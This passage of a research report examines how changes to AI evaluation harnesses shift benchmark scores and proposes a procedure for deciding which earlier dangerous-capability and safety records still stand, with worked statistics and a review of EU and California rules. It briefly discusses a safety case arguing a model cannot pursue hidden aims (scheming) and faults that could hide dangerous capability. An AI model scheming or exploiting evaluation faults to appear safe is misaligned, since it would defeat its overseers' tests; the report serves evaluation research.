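Suppose the true shift is zero. The evaluator's estimate will still vary by chance, with a standard error of $\sqrt{d/n}$. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and the estimate itself will be within 1.645 standard errors of zero 90% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the margin $\delta$ has to leave room for both:

$$\delta \ge (1.645+1.645)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx(1.645+1.645)^2\,\frac{d}{\delta^2}$$

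The number of items grows with the square of the precision, so halving the margin requires four times as many.

| Share of verdicts that differ | 2-point margin | 5-point margin | 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1,620 | 260 | 65 |
| 20% | 5,410 | 870 | 220 |

A small true shift makes the test harder to pass. If 6% of verdicts differ and the new harness moves scores by 1 point, showing that the shift is below 2 points takes about 5,100 items, compared with 1,620 if there were no true shift.

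*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) ran into this limit with questions from the American law school admission test. It tested for equivalence within 2 points on a set of 1,037 questions, but not on the official test, which had only 77. By the formula, 1,037 questions are enough only if fewer than 4% of verdicts differ. A rate that low is plausible for models that get nearly every question right, but not for most agent tests.

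Many safety tests are much smaller. With 100 hacking tasks and 20% of verdicts differing between the harnesses, the smallest margin the developer could expect to meet is about 15 points. The model scored 15 against a cut-off of 20, so a shift of five tasks would change the decision, and running each task once under each harness can't rule out a shift of that size.

Running each task several times helps, because some verdicts differ only by chance. A model that solves a task half the time will get different verdicts on half the pairs of runs, even if the harness stays the same. The evaluator can measure this chance variation by running the old harness twice and counting the disagreements. If 14% of verdicts differ between two runs of the old harness and 15% differ between the old and new ones, the new harness has probably changed very little.

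Repeated runs don't replace additional tasks, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, a model either always passed the task or always failed it, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. A second run usually gives the same result as the first, so an evaluator often learns more from a new task.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. METR's 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and a harness change that affects one member of a family may well affect the others. The test then has fewer independent items than tasks, so the evaluator should calculate the standard error from families instead of single tasks.

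METR says one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing. An evaluator comparing five models under two harnesses will therefore probably run the full comparison only for major changes, and only after quicker regression tests have ruled out simple faults.

### Choosing the margin

The statistics can't determine how large a shift matters. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* chose 3 points on a 100-point scale because this was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. *NOLLI* chose 10 points because it allowed the same tolerance when sorting puzzles by difficulty.

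Neither reason would be good enough for a safety threshold. A shift smaller than the disagreement between raters can still move a model across the cut-off. The margin should be smaller than the shift that would change the decision, which depends on how close the score is to the cut-off. *The Deterministic Horizon* shows the problem with too generous a margin. It tested for equivalence within 5 points but also treated 5 points as the smallest effect worth reporting, and it acknowledges that a model could pass the equivalence test and still have an effect of about that size.

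An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the harness passes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data would support instead of choosing one. In the hacking example, this would be about 15 tasks, the upper end of the 90% interval. Readers can then use their own cut-offs to judge whether the shift matters. However, a developer still needs to decide in advance what it will do with the number, because otherwise it can declare any result small enough.

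### Whether a shift applies to other models

The main weakness of a bridging comparison is that it measures the shift only for the models it includes. Evaluators often want to apply the result to other models, especially ones they can no longer run.

The horizons of METR's five models fell by about 6% on average under *Inspect*, but the individual changes ranged from −35% to +34%. If the five were a random sample of models, a rough calculation from these changes would put a sixth model's horizon under *Inspect* between 0.4 and 2.1 times its Vivaria value, with 95% confidence. That range includes chance variation between runs, so the effect of switching harnesses probably varies less between models than the range suggests. Even so, subtracting 6% from a model's old horizon would not be a reliable correction.

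The effect of changing harnesses on one model may not predict the effect on another, even a closely related one. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking conduct rules under five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. Averaged over the models, the harnesses had similar results, with 87.3% to 92.1% of cases handled correctly. But the choice of harness had a significant effect on deepseek-v4-flash and no detectable effect on deepseek-v4.1-flash. A direct test of whether the effect differed between models fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so this evidence is only suggestive.

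*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that a scaffold with worked examples was one of the two best for Claude Sonnet and the second worst for Claude Haiku, though the study used only 15 tasks. Such differences may arise because developers train their models to work with particular tools. Zhang and colleagues note that on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, a scaffold from the model's own developer.

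Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, offer a way to think about this. They analysed about 30,000 agent runs on 22 benchmarks and separated the effect that a scaffold has on every model from the effect that is peculiar to one model. Applied to a harness change, the shift for model $m$ is

$$s_m=a+c_m$$

where $a$ is the common part and $c_m$ is the part specific to that model. If $c_m$ were always zero, an evaluator could subtract $a$ from every new score and compare the result with old ones. The ranking of the models would not change either. But Hardy and colleagues found that the specific part can be large. They calculated how well two scaffolds agree about the ranking of the same models on the same tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and got values from 0.15 to 0.85 depending on the benchmark. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing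 the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

Adding tasks doesn't solve this problem. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by only about 0.10, because the evaluations used too few scaffolds. Adding models to a bridging comparison also helps less than one might expect. If $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the specific part and the evaluator has measured $k$ models precisely, the error in predicting the shift for another model has a standard deviation of

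$$\sigma_c\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

Going from five models to 20 reduces the prediction's uncertainty only from $1.10\,\sigma_c$ to $1.02\,\sigma_c$. The additional models mainly improve the estimate of $\sigma_c$, which the evaluator needs to judge that uncertainty.

Some evidence indicates that shifts transfer better than this suggests. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared the same models under different coding harnesses and found paired differences in pass rate of 0 to 8 points, only the largest of which was statistically distinguishable from zero. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way whichever model it ran. For instance, OpenHands-SDK often ran out of turns, and OpenCode often ran out of time while the agent was idle. The model-specific part of a shift may also be smaller after an ordinary update than after a switch to a different product.

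The best solution is to rerun the model whose score matters. An evaluator who can't should choose several models of roughly the same ability from different developers. Models near the top of the scale are a poor choice, as they are in a regression suite. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level by May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) described such capabilities as getting harder to measure.

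If the evaluator knows how the update affects a run, the old logs can narrow the range of scores that a model no longer available might have received under the new harness. Suppose the new harness raises the step limit from 50 to 200 and changes nothing else, and the agent was never told the limit. Runs that ended before step 50 would have had the same results under the new harness, apart from chance. If the model failed 85 of 100 tasks but hit the limit on only three of those, the higher limit could have raised its score from 15 to at most 18. If it hit the limit on 12, its score could have reached 27, and the evaluator couldn't tell from the logs alone whether it would have exceeded 20.

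## Deciding which earlier safety records still stand

A developer that updates its harness may have hundreds of older evaluation records. Rerunning every test is usually impractical, and trusting every old score would be unsafe. The procedure proposed here for sorting the records combines the drug and laboratory rules with the experience of the Open LLM Leaderboard and METR, but nobody has tried it as a whole. The developer establishes why the harness changed, gives each affected record one of five outcomes, and checks how far each safety score was from its limit.

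### The reason for the change

If the new version is an improvement, such as a prompt that suits newer models better, old results are still valid for the old method. A score of 22% with the old prompt still stands, but it shouldn't be compared with a score from the new one. If the developer instead finds a defect in the old version, the earlier results need to be reviewed, because they may be wrong even for the old method. A change in what the test measures, such as new tasks or a longer time limit, starts a new series of scores.

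Maintainers don't always make clear which of these has happened. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, gives examples from τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Since release 2.0.0, its maintainers have kept old and new results on separate tabs, with a warning that they are not comparable. An earlier release changed the pass criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and its notes listed the edits without a similar warning. When Liu regraded 800 stored conversations under the new criteria, 77 verdicts changed, and models' scores shifted by −7 to +2.5 points.

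One release often contains several changes. The Open LLM Leaderboard's new mathematics scorer, for instance, both relaxed a rule and fixed a defect. A developer should classify each change separately and apply the most severe resulting outcome to the record.

A review of earlier records can also begin without an update. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the grader for one airline benchmark ran only when a conversation formally ended. A general-purpose scaffold often stopped without triggering that ending, so the harness recorded about half of the scaffold's runs as failures without grading them. Liu found this by reading the published logs.

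Sometimes part of the harness changes without an announcement. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated fairness audits of commercially served models over 13 months and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. A developer whose judge runs on another company's computers has the same problem. The developer can have the judge regrade a fixed set of answers every month and treat any clear shift in the grades as a change to the harness.

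### Five outcomes

| Outcome | When it applies | What the developer may use the record for |
|---|---|---|
| Stands | The change could not affect the score, or any shift is within the equivalence margin | Everything it supported before |
| Stands but is not comparable | The result is sound for its own method, but the new harness measures differently | Describing the model under the old method, and comparisons within the old series |
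| Recalculated from stored outputs | The fault or change affects only scoring or analysis, and the stored data are sufficient | The new score replaces the old one in decisions, and both stay on file |
| Suspended until rerun | The score could be wrong by enough to matter, and the stored data can't settle it | No new decisions, and existing ones only until a deadline |
| Withdrawn | The score is wrong or meaningless, and nobody can repair it | Nothing except the history of the fault |

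*Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic, already distinguishes faulty results from outdated ones. Two published runs had near-zero scores on one part of the test, which pointed to a technical failure. The maintainers publicly retracted both runs, revoked their certificates but kept them on file, and retested the models. When they later made the harness more robust and reran the whole leaderboard, they marked the old runs as superseded, because nothing was wrong with them.

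Recalculation is the most useful outcome after a defect because it needs no new model runs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a large correction of this kind. The scoring function of the benchmark τ-bench checks an agent's work by carrying out the correct solution in the same database, and it never restores the database's earlier contents. Chen's harness scored each run after the session had ended, so it often compared the correct solution with itself. Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database for all 4,320 runs, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and these differences changed which agent came first, so subtracting the average error from every score would not have corrected the ranking.

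But recalculation can't recover something the harness never recorded. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a system of AI research assistants, at first found almost no difference (0.010 to 0.023) in how faithfully answers kept to their sources. The result held for two models and three runs, which made it look more reliable than it was. The harness had been recording the system's work with an outdated list of search tools, which left out two later stages of the process. Recording everything again with the full list gave a difference of 0.258 for one model and 0.336 for the other.

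Recalculation can also introduce errors. τ²-bench's regrading command misread the type of four stored files and rebuilt their test environment without the simulated customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command still printed them as ordinary results. Before accepting recalculated scores, a developer should apply the same method to records that the fault did not affect and confirm that it reproduces the old verdicts. Liu did this for the airline benchmark and reproduced the stored verdict in all 1,951 graded records.

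The deadline for suspended records comes from *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for connecting evidence about AI systems to decisions about their use. Evidence that needs a retest can support an existing authorisation until a stated date, but it can't support a new decision or give the system more authority. This seems a fair compromise, because taking a model out of service over a scoring error that may turn out to be harmless has drawbacks, and a suspension without a deadline could last indefinitely.

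### Sorting by the part that changed

The table gives the usual outcome for an old record after a change to each part of the harness.

| Part changed | Example | Outcome for the old record |
|---|---|---|
| Log display or documentation | A new filter in the log viewer | Stands |
| Scorer, with full answers stored | The leaderboard's new mathematics scorer | Recalculated |
| Scorer, without the data it needs | The MMLU fix of 2023 | Suspended until rerun |
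| Scale | The leaderboard's normalisation change | Recalculated, if subtask scores exist |
| Statistical analysis | METR's regularisation correction | Recalculated |
| Judge | New judges for MentalChat16K | Recalculated, with the new judge grading the stored responses |
| Construction of prompts | Long prompts that lost the test question | Suspended until rerun |
| Framework and scaffold | METR's move from Vivaria to *Inspect* | Stands but is not comparable |
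| Tasks or time limits | MLE-Bench 3-A to 4-B | Stands but is not comparable, and a new series begins |
| A benchmark with no working version | DROP in 2023 | Withdrawn |

It is debatable whether the MMLU fix invalidated earlier scores. LLaMA-65B's 48.8% was a correct result for full-answer scoring, and Hugging Face did not claim that any one method was the true one. If the score had been labeled as full-answer scoring, it would still stand, but it would not be comparable with scores from other methods. However, the leaderboard labeled it only "MMLU", which misled readers who compared it with scores from the original method.

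A "suspended" label would also have helped readers during the reruns. In the thread *i have proof that show the evals shouldn't be trusted*, a user doubted that one version of the WizardLM model could score about 60 when another scored only 30. Staff replied that they had rerun all models with the fixed MMLU code but were still rerunning some Llama scores.

The old leaderboard became a separate series because Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks when it changed the normalisation. The normalisation change alone would not have required a new series.

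METR's move to *Inspect* affected the five models in its comparison very differently, so no single correction would suit the models it did not rerun. METR (2026) was right to leave their old estimates in a separate series. The regularisation mistake affected the 50% horizons and, according to METR (2026), generally made the 80% horizons too short. A look-back should therefore cover every figure calculated from the faulty analysis. METR's public page lists the correction in a dated log, so someone who copied a number in February can find out that it changed.

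The table doesn't show whether an error raised or lowered the score, which matters in a safety test. If a sandbox contained the solutions to some hacking tasks and the model still scored below the limit, the record still supports the conclusion that the model was below the limit, because the fault could only have helped it. Partial grading can instead make a score too low. The maintainers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard now label the partly graded airline scores as a lower bound, and Liu's regrading raised the scaffold's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the tasks he examined. A lower bound on a hacking score can't rule out danger, because the true score could be above the limit.

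### How far the score was from the limit

A record of a dangerous-capability test should continue to support a decision only if the score would probably have been below the limit under the new harness too. If $s$ is the old score, $\delta$ the largest plausible upward shift, $e$ the sampling error and $L$ the limit, the rule is

$$s+\delta+e<L$$

In an invented case, a model solved 22% of 400 hacking tasks, and the developer's limit is 30%. The developer has updated its scaffold and thinks the new version could raise the score by up to 6 points. The one-sided 95% sampling error is

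$$e=1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.22\times0.78}{400}}\approx 3.4\text{ points}$$

The sum is 22 + 6 + 3.4 = 31.4%, which is above the limit, so the developer suspends the record. A model that scored 20% would have kept its record, since 20 + 6 + 3.3 = 29.3%. A larger test would also have helped, since with 1,600 tasks the sampling error at 22% is 1.7 points and the sum is 29.7%.

If the developer can rerun the whole test, it should use the new score and doesn't need the rule. Otherwise it has to estimate $\delta$, perhaps by rerunning a random sample of the tasks with the same model, or by running a bridging comparison with similar models and allowing for this one to behave differently. If it has done neither, it should assume the largest shift that others have measured for a comparable change. Li and colleagues found a 21.7-point range on one benchmark between three packages with nominally the same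 settings. A developer that switched packages without measuring the shift itself would then have to set aside almost every record near a limit, so it has good reason to run a bridging comparison. In the invented case, the record would stand if a comparison put the largest plausible shift below 4.6 points.

Adding the two allowances is deliberately strict, because the shift and the sampling error are unlikely to both be at their worst. Suppose the 6 points come from an estimated shift of 2 with a one-sided error of 4. If that error is independent of the sampling error, the developer can combine them as

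$$22+2+\sqrt{4^2+3.4^2}\approx 29.2\%$$

and the record stands. This is legitimate if both errors really are statistical. Often $\delta$ is partly a judgment about how an untested model would react to a new scaffold, and the square root then gives a false impression of precision. A developer should choose the method before it knows the outcome.

The rule also identifies records that were weak to begin with. In the earlier hacking example, the model solved 15 of 100 tasks, and the cut-off was 20%. Adding the sampling error of 5.9 points gives 20.9%, which is above the cut-off even if the harness never changes, so the test was too small to support the decision.

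Under this rule, an improvement can suspend a safety record even though the old result was correct for its own method. This is stricter than the drug rules, which don't require a laboratory to retest past batches when better software becomes available. The stricter rule is justified when the developer claims that a model *can't* do something dangerous, since other people may use the better scaffold. If the developer's policy said at the time that the 30% limit was chosen specifically for the old harness, the old score still meets that limit. But the developer then needs a new limit for the new harness, and it still has to ask whether the better scaffold makes the model dangerous.

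If a high score is reassuring, as in a test that counts refusals of harmful requests, the developer subtracts the allowances from the score and checks that the result, $s-\delta-e$, is still above the required minimum.

Suspending one record can remove the evidence that other, untested models are safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points to an assumption in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. If a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google DeepMind assumes that other models developed before the next regular test do too. If a faulty harness produced the tested model's score, all of those models need to be reassessed. An evaluation record should therefore list the decisions and other records that depend on it.

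### Expiry dates, triggers and claims

Published proposals agree that evidence about AI systems should not count forever, but they differ on what should end its use. Some rely on time. Gilda and Gilda would give every score an expiry date. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) models evidence as losing value exponentially, but acknowledges that real decay is often sudden. An exponential curve fits harness defects especially badly, because the affected score was wrong from the first day. Expiry dates are still useful as a backstop for faults and changes that nobody has noticed.

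Others rely on events. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls for explicit conditions that state which changes invalidate earlier claims and how much revalidation follows. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish the triggers for reconsidering a test and the process for acting on them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. DeepMind's case argued that a model lacked the abilities needed to pursue hidden aims. Its reviewers recommended both approaches, asking for a justification of how long the case would remain valid and a statement of what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

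The event-based proposals also try to limit how much work each change creates. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), an update reopens only the steps of the argument whose subject, conditions or assumptions it alters, and evidence about the rest can stay in use. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, applies a similar idea to the wording of claims. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" remains true, while "large language models achieve 68%" may not. Current rankings and statements about what AI can't do are the most sensitive to a new model or a material harness change, while findings about how people use AI usually last longer. Most safety records support a claim that some model can't yet do something, so they fall in the more sensitive group.

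Srivastava's proposal is the most detailed. Each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how critical each one is. For a critical component, a major change invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a retest, and a patch requires human review. For a component that is only relevant, each response drops one step, so a major change requires a retest and a patch has no effect. This is quick to apply because nobody has to estimate a score shift.

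It has two weaknesses as a rule for harness changes. Srivastava's list of components covers the deployed system, including its prompts, tools and data, but not the software used to test it. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on scores. Most programmers would call EleutherAI's MGSM fix a patch, although it raised one score by 50 points. Sorting changes by the part edited and then checking the distance to the limit takes more work, but would catch that fix.

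None of these schemes has much evidence behind it. Srivastava demonstrates the method only on an invented customer-service agent, and Iacono says the classification of claims is not a validated expiry schedule. Workload is another concern. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that continuously updated safety cases can overwhelm their maintainers with evidence, and that suitable standards and automation don't yet exist. A procedure that starts only when the harness changes or someone finds a fault should be easier to sustain.

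### When the model or its outputs are gone

If a provider has withdrawn a model, a record marked "suspended until rerun" could stay suspended forever. The developer should first try to recalculate the score or use the logs to work out the most it could have changed. If neither works and the deadline passes, it should stop using the record as evidence for any current decision. Losing the record may matter little if nobody can use the model any more, but it matters more if the record serves as a baseline for newer models, as when a developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor. The developer then needs a baseline it can still run, or separate evidence about the new model. The loss also matters more for an open model, because people who downloaded it can keep using it after every provider has dropped it.

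Lost outputs are a more avoidable problem. Without them, the developer can't apply a corrected scorer, but can still calculate a worst case from a list of which tasks the model passed. In the invented case, the model solved 88 of 400 tasks. If the developer learns that the scorer sometimes rejected correct solutions to 12 tasks, and the model was marked as failing ten of those, the worst case is that all ten solutions were correct. The score would then be 98 out of 400, or 24.5%. Adding the sampling error of 3.5 points gives 28.0%, so the developer wouldn't have to suspend the record for this fault alone. If the model had been marked as failing 20 affected tasks, the score could be 27% and the total 30.7%, and the developer would have to suspend the record.

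If only the overall percentage survives, the developer can't determine how much the fault shifted the result and should assume the largest shift it could have caused. A more lenient rule would reward developers for deleting outputs, because a record without details would be harder to overturn than one with them. The same assumption should apply to older tests, though this may seem harsh because their developers had no reason to expect a later review.

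### Many small updates

A record can survive every update on its own and still fail after several. In the invented case, the sampling error leaves 4.6 points between the score and the limit. Suppose each update could raise scores by up to 1 point. Any single update passes easily, with a sum of 26.4%. After four updates the total is 29.4%, and after the fifth it is 30.4%. The developer therefore has to add up the allowances since the version that produced the record:

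$$s+e+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\delta_i<L$$

Srivastava does not model such accumulation and tells organisations to set their own limit for it. The distance between a record's score and the threshold provides one, so the limit differs from record to record. A model that scored 5% could go through many more updates before reaching its limit than one that scored 22%.

The sum is probably too pessimistic if some updates raise scores and others lower them. If the shifts were independent and equally likely to go either way, their typical total would grow only with the square root of the number of updates. That assumption is risky for capability tests because bug fixes probably recover lost successes more often than they remove undeserved ones, so the shifts tend to add up. Comparing the original version directly with the current one removes the need for the assumption. If the comparison shows that all five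 updates together could have raised the score by at most 2 points, the total is 27.4% and the record stands again. This requires the developer to keep the original version working.

### Who looks for the faults

Developers re-examine earlier results only if someone finds a fault, and they have some control over which faults they find. If a developer searches the transcripts of a hacking test only for successes achieved by cheating, every error it finds will lower the score. The corrected score will be too low if the harness also rejected valid solutions, even if each correction is accurate. A developer that reviews 50 successes should also review about as many failures and report how many errors it found in each group.

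Fixed tests leave less room for choice. Chen proposes eight checks for scoring code. Three use runs with known verdicts, like the control solutions in a regression suite. The other five include a check that scoring a run does not alter the database. Chen tested the checks by inserting seven kinds of defect into scoring programs, in 57 combinations, and the checks detected 54. Chen couldn't apply them to a second, independently built benchmark, so they are not universal.

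Outsiders have less reason to ignore an inconvenient fault. Liu needed only a few days and no model runs to find the problems in the two leaderboards. The maintainers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard confirmed the three on their leaderboard within five weeks, while τ²-bench's maintainers had not replied to his reports after two months. Outsiders also make mistakes, and Liu later published a correction because his first audit had overlooked 73 graded runs. Public logs made this work possible, but a developer can't safely publish transcripts of a successful attack. For such tests, it would have to give selected reviewers access under an agreement.

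### Incentives to hide faults or minimise them

One objection to strict invalidation is that it discourages people from reporting faults. An engineer who knows that a bug report could suspend the evidence behind a released model may decide not to file it, and managers may decide not to look for bugs. Maintainers responded quickly to Liu's reports, but this is weak evidence against the objection because they lost very little by adding notes to their pages and leaving the numbers unchanged. A company that might have to restrict a profitable model has far more to lose.

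This is a strong argument against invalidating every record whenever someone finds a bug. It is weaker against a procedure in which most scoring faults lead to a recalculation and a suspended record keeps supporting the existing decision until a deadline. The developer can reduce the disincentive further by treating a fault the same way whoever finds it, and by treating concealment as much more serious than the original mistake. Some disincentive will remain, because the rule cannot protect anyone unless it sometimes has unwelcome consequences.

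The opposite objection is that a test of whether a fault matters lets developers judge in their own favor. In the invented case, the record stands if the developer estimates the largest plausible shift at 4.5 points, but not if it estimates 4.7. Someone who wants to keep the model on the market can easily find an argument for the lower number. The FDA's guidance on production software has a similar weakness, since manufacturers classify the risk of their own changes.

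Li and colleagues describe how to restrict this kind of choice. Before running their comparison, they recorded in a dated commit which harness settings they would allow and how they would measure disagreement between them. They chose the pass marks and which results to highlight afterwards, and disclosed this. A developer could likewise commit to a method for estimating $\delta$ for each type of change before it knows which records are at risk.

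Missing information should also count against the developer. If a record doesn't declare what it depends on, Srivastava requires a retest after any change larger than a patch. For systems that could cause serious harm, the method also requires evidence from outside the team that built the system, and approval from someone who isn't responsible for the evaluation or the business. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* suggests that the amount of retesting should depend partly on how opaque the change is. By that reasoning, an undocumented update to a judge calls for more retesting than a ten-line edit that anyone can read.

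Even with these precautions, the developer still has to judge what counts as plausible. It can at least publish the score, the allowance for a shift, the sampling error and the limit separately, so that a reader who thinks 4.5 points is too low can try another number and check whether the record still stands.

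## What AI rules and developers' practice require now

AI developers have no direct equivalent of the drug rules on revalidation. The closest is a clause in the European Union's code of practice that covers faulty evaluations but does not mention harnesses. California's law on advanced AI has no such clause, and the main federal bills in the United States have not passed.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to show compliance with them. Its Safety and Security chapter deals with severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, get access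 to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It also describes how it ran and scored each evaluation, and how scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings. A conscientious developer would name the harness version here, but the measure doesn't require it.

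The company also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but too few to find most faults. If a parser fault affects 5% of runs, the chance that five random samples include an affected run is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. With 60 samples, the chance is about 95%.

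Measure 7.6 comes closest to a revalidation rule. A company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the risks being acceptable has been "materially undermined". One example is developments that damage the external validity of its evaluations, meaning how well they predict a model's behaviour outside the test. A parser that discards correct answers is a different problem, because it makes the score wrong even within the test. But the same example also covers developments that "for other reasons suggest that the systemic risk assessment conducted is materially inaccurate", which would include a serious harness fault. Some improvements would also require an update, since a material advance in evaluation methods is another listed ground.

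The table applies this measure and California's Senate Bill 53 to the invented hacking test, in which a model solved 15 of 100 tasks and the cut-off was 20. The answers are an interpretation of the texts, and no regulator or court has ruled on such a case.

| What the developer learns | Does the EU code call for an updated report? | Does SB 53 call for a new report? |
|---|---|---|
| A parser fault hid two solved tasks, so the score should be 17 | Probably not | No |
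| The fault hid six, so the score should be 21 | Yes | No, but repeating the old score could be misleading |
| A better public scaffold raises the score to 24 | Probably yes | No, but an old claim of safety could become misleading |
| The developer has changed harness and not measured the shift | Unclear | No |

The last row is the weak spot because a developer that doesn't measure the shift may never have "reasonable grounds" to believe that anything is wrong. The code requires evaluations to be reproducible and free of methodological shortcomings, and an unmeasured harness change arguably fails that standard. But a developer could equally argue that the new harness meets it and that the old report was sound when written.

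The timing of updates is another problem. A company should finish an update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for it. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access, counted from when the update is "confirmed", which the glossary defines as having passed the company's own approval procedures. Slow internal approval therefore delays the AI Office's access. The first report of a serious incident has a much firmer deadline of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

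Signatories also have to update the report on their most capable models every six months, which sounds like the periodic review by European drug manufacturers. However, a company is exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. Because the exemption doesn't take the evaluation method into account, an unaltered model could keep a faulty score for years unless someone happened to find the fault.

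The code gives better guidance on what happens once an update is due. The company repeats its full risk assessment but can reuse the parts that are still appropriate, much as a laboratory revalidates only what a change affects. The new report has a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. The company must keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but this requirement doesn't mention the raw outputs needed for rescoring.

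### Models that rely on another model's score

A new model can skip parts of the process, including outside evaluation, if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has been through it. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general ability and of the relevant risk.

A harness change can distort this comparison. Suppose the reference model scored 40% last year. The new model would have scored 46% under the same harness, but it scores 39% under a later version that wrongly rejects some answers, so it appears to qualify when it shouldn't. Under the code, companies should allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error, but the code doesn't require them to run both models under the same harness or measure the difference between versions.

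It does cover dependent models, which most AI rules and proposals leave out. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference or put the dependent model through everything it skipped. Six months is a long time if the dependent model is on sale and the reference model's score was badly wrong. Still, the company has to know which models depend on which results, and it couldn't do a look-back without knowing this.

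The code also requires a company to leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the limits of the company's assessment, including the past accuracy of similar assessments and the chance that its evaluators failed to bring out all of a model's abilities. This margin could include an allowance for harness changes. The company chooses the margin's size but must give details in the Model Report, where the AI Office can question them.

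### California and the federal bills

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Before or when they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

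A new or modified model triggers that report, but a changed or faulty test does not. A test that understated a danger counts as a "critical safety incident" only if something else happens, such as a death or injury from loss of control of the model.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that published a score of 15 before anyone knew of the fault would probably be protected. It would have a weaker defence if it repeated the score after its engineers had corrected it to 21. It is less clear whether leaving the old figure on a web page counts as making a statement.

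The framework itself is a more promising route. Large developers must comply with the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if they don't. A developer that committed in its framework to suspending any safety score after a serious harness fault would be legally bound to do so. If it later made a material change to the framework, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers don't have to include such a rule, though, and one that leaves its harness out of its framework takes on no extra duty.

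The law also protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An engineer who finds that a parser hid a model's ability to help build a weapon might well be covered, but one who finds or only suspects a smaller error could be less sure of protection.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

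In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare who would do the testing and who could stop a release under the three main proposals in Congress. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which they say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The comparison mentions no duty to revisit a result when the test that produced it changes.

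An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act came closer. Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the July bill included independent audits and ongoing assessments. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, those who submitted reports could also amend them. This is useful, but a developer with a reassuring score has little reason to correct its report.

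### What developers publish

Developers already correct and revise results without a specific legal duty to do so. Anthropic's correction to Claude Opus 4.6's score is a good example because the company gave the old figure, the new one and the reason. Readers can check that the figures are plausible, since three disallowed answers and a fall of 0.24 percentage points imply a test of about 1,250 questions.

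OpenAI's second set of alignment results for GPT-6 Astra was also helpful because it let readers compare that model with later ones. But the results are incomplete if readers can't tell whether the company improved a sound test or repaired a broken one. A one-line label for each changed test would make this clear.

Google DeepMind extends a Gemini 2.5 Pro result to untested models. If it corrected that result, readers would also need a list of the other conclusions that had changed.

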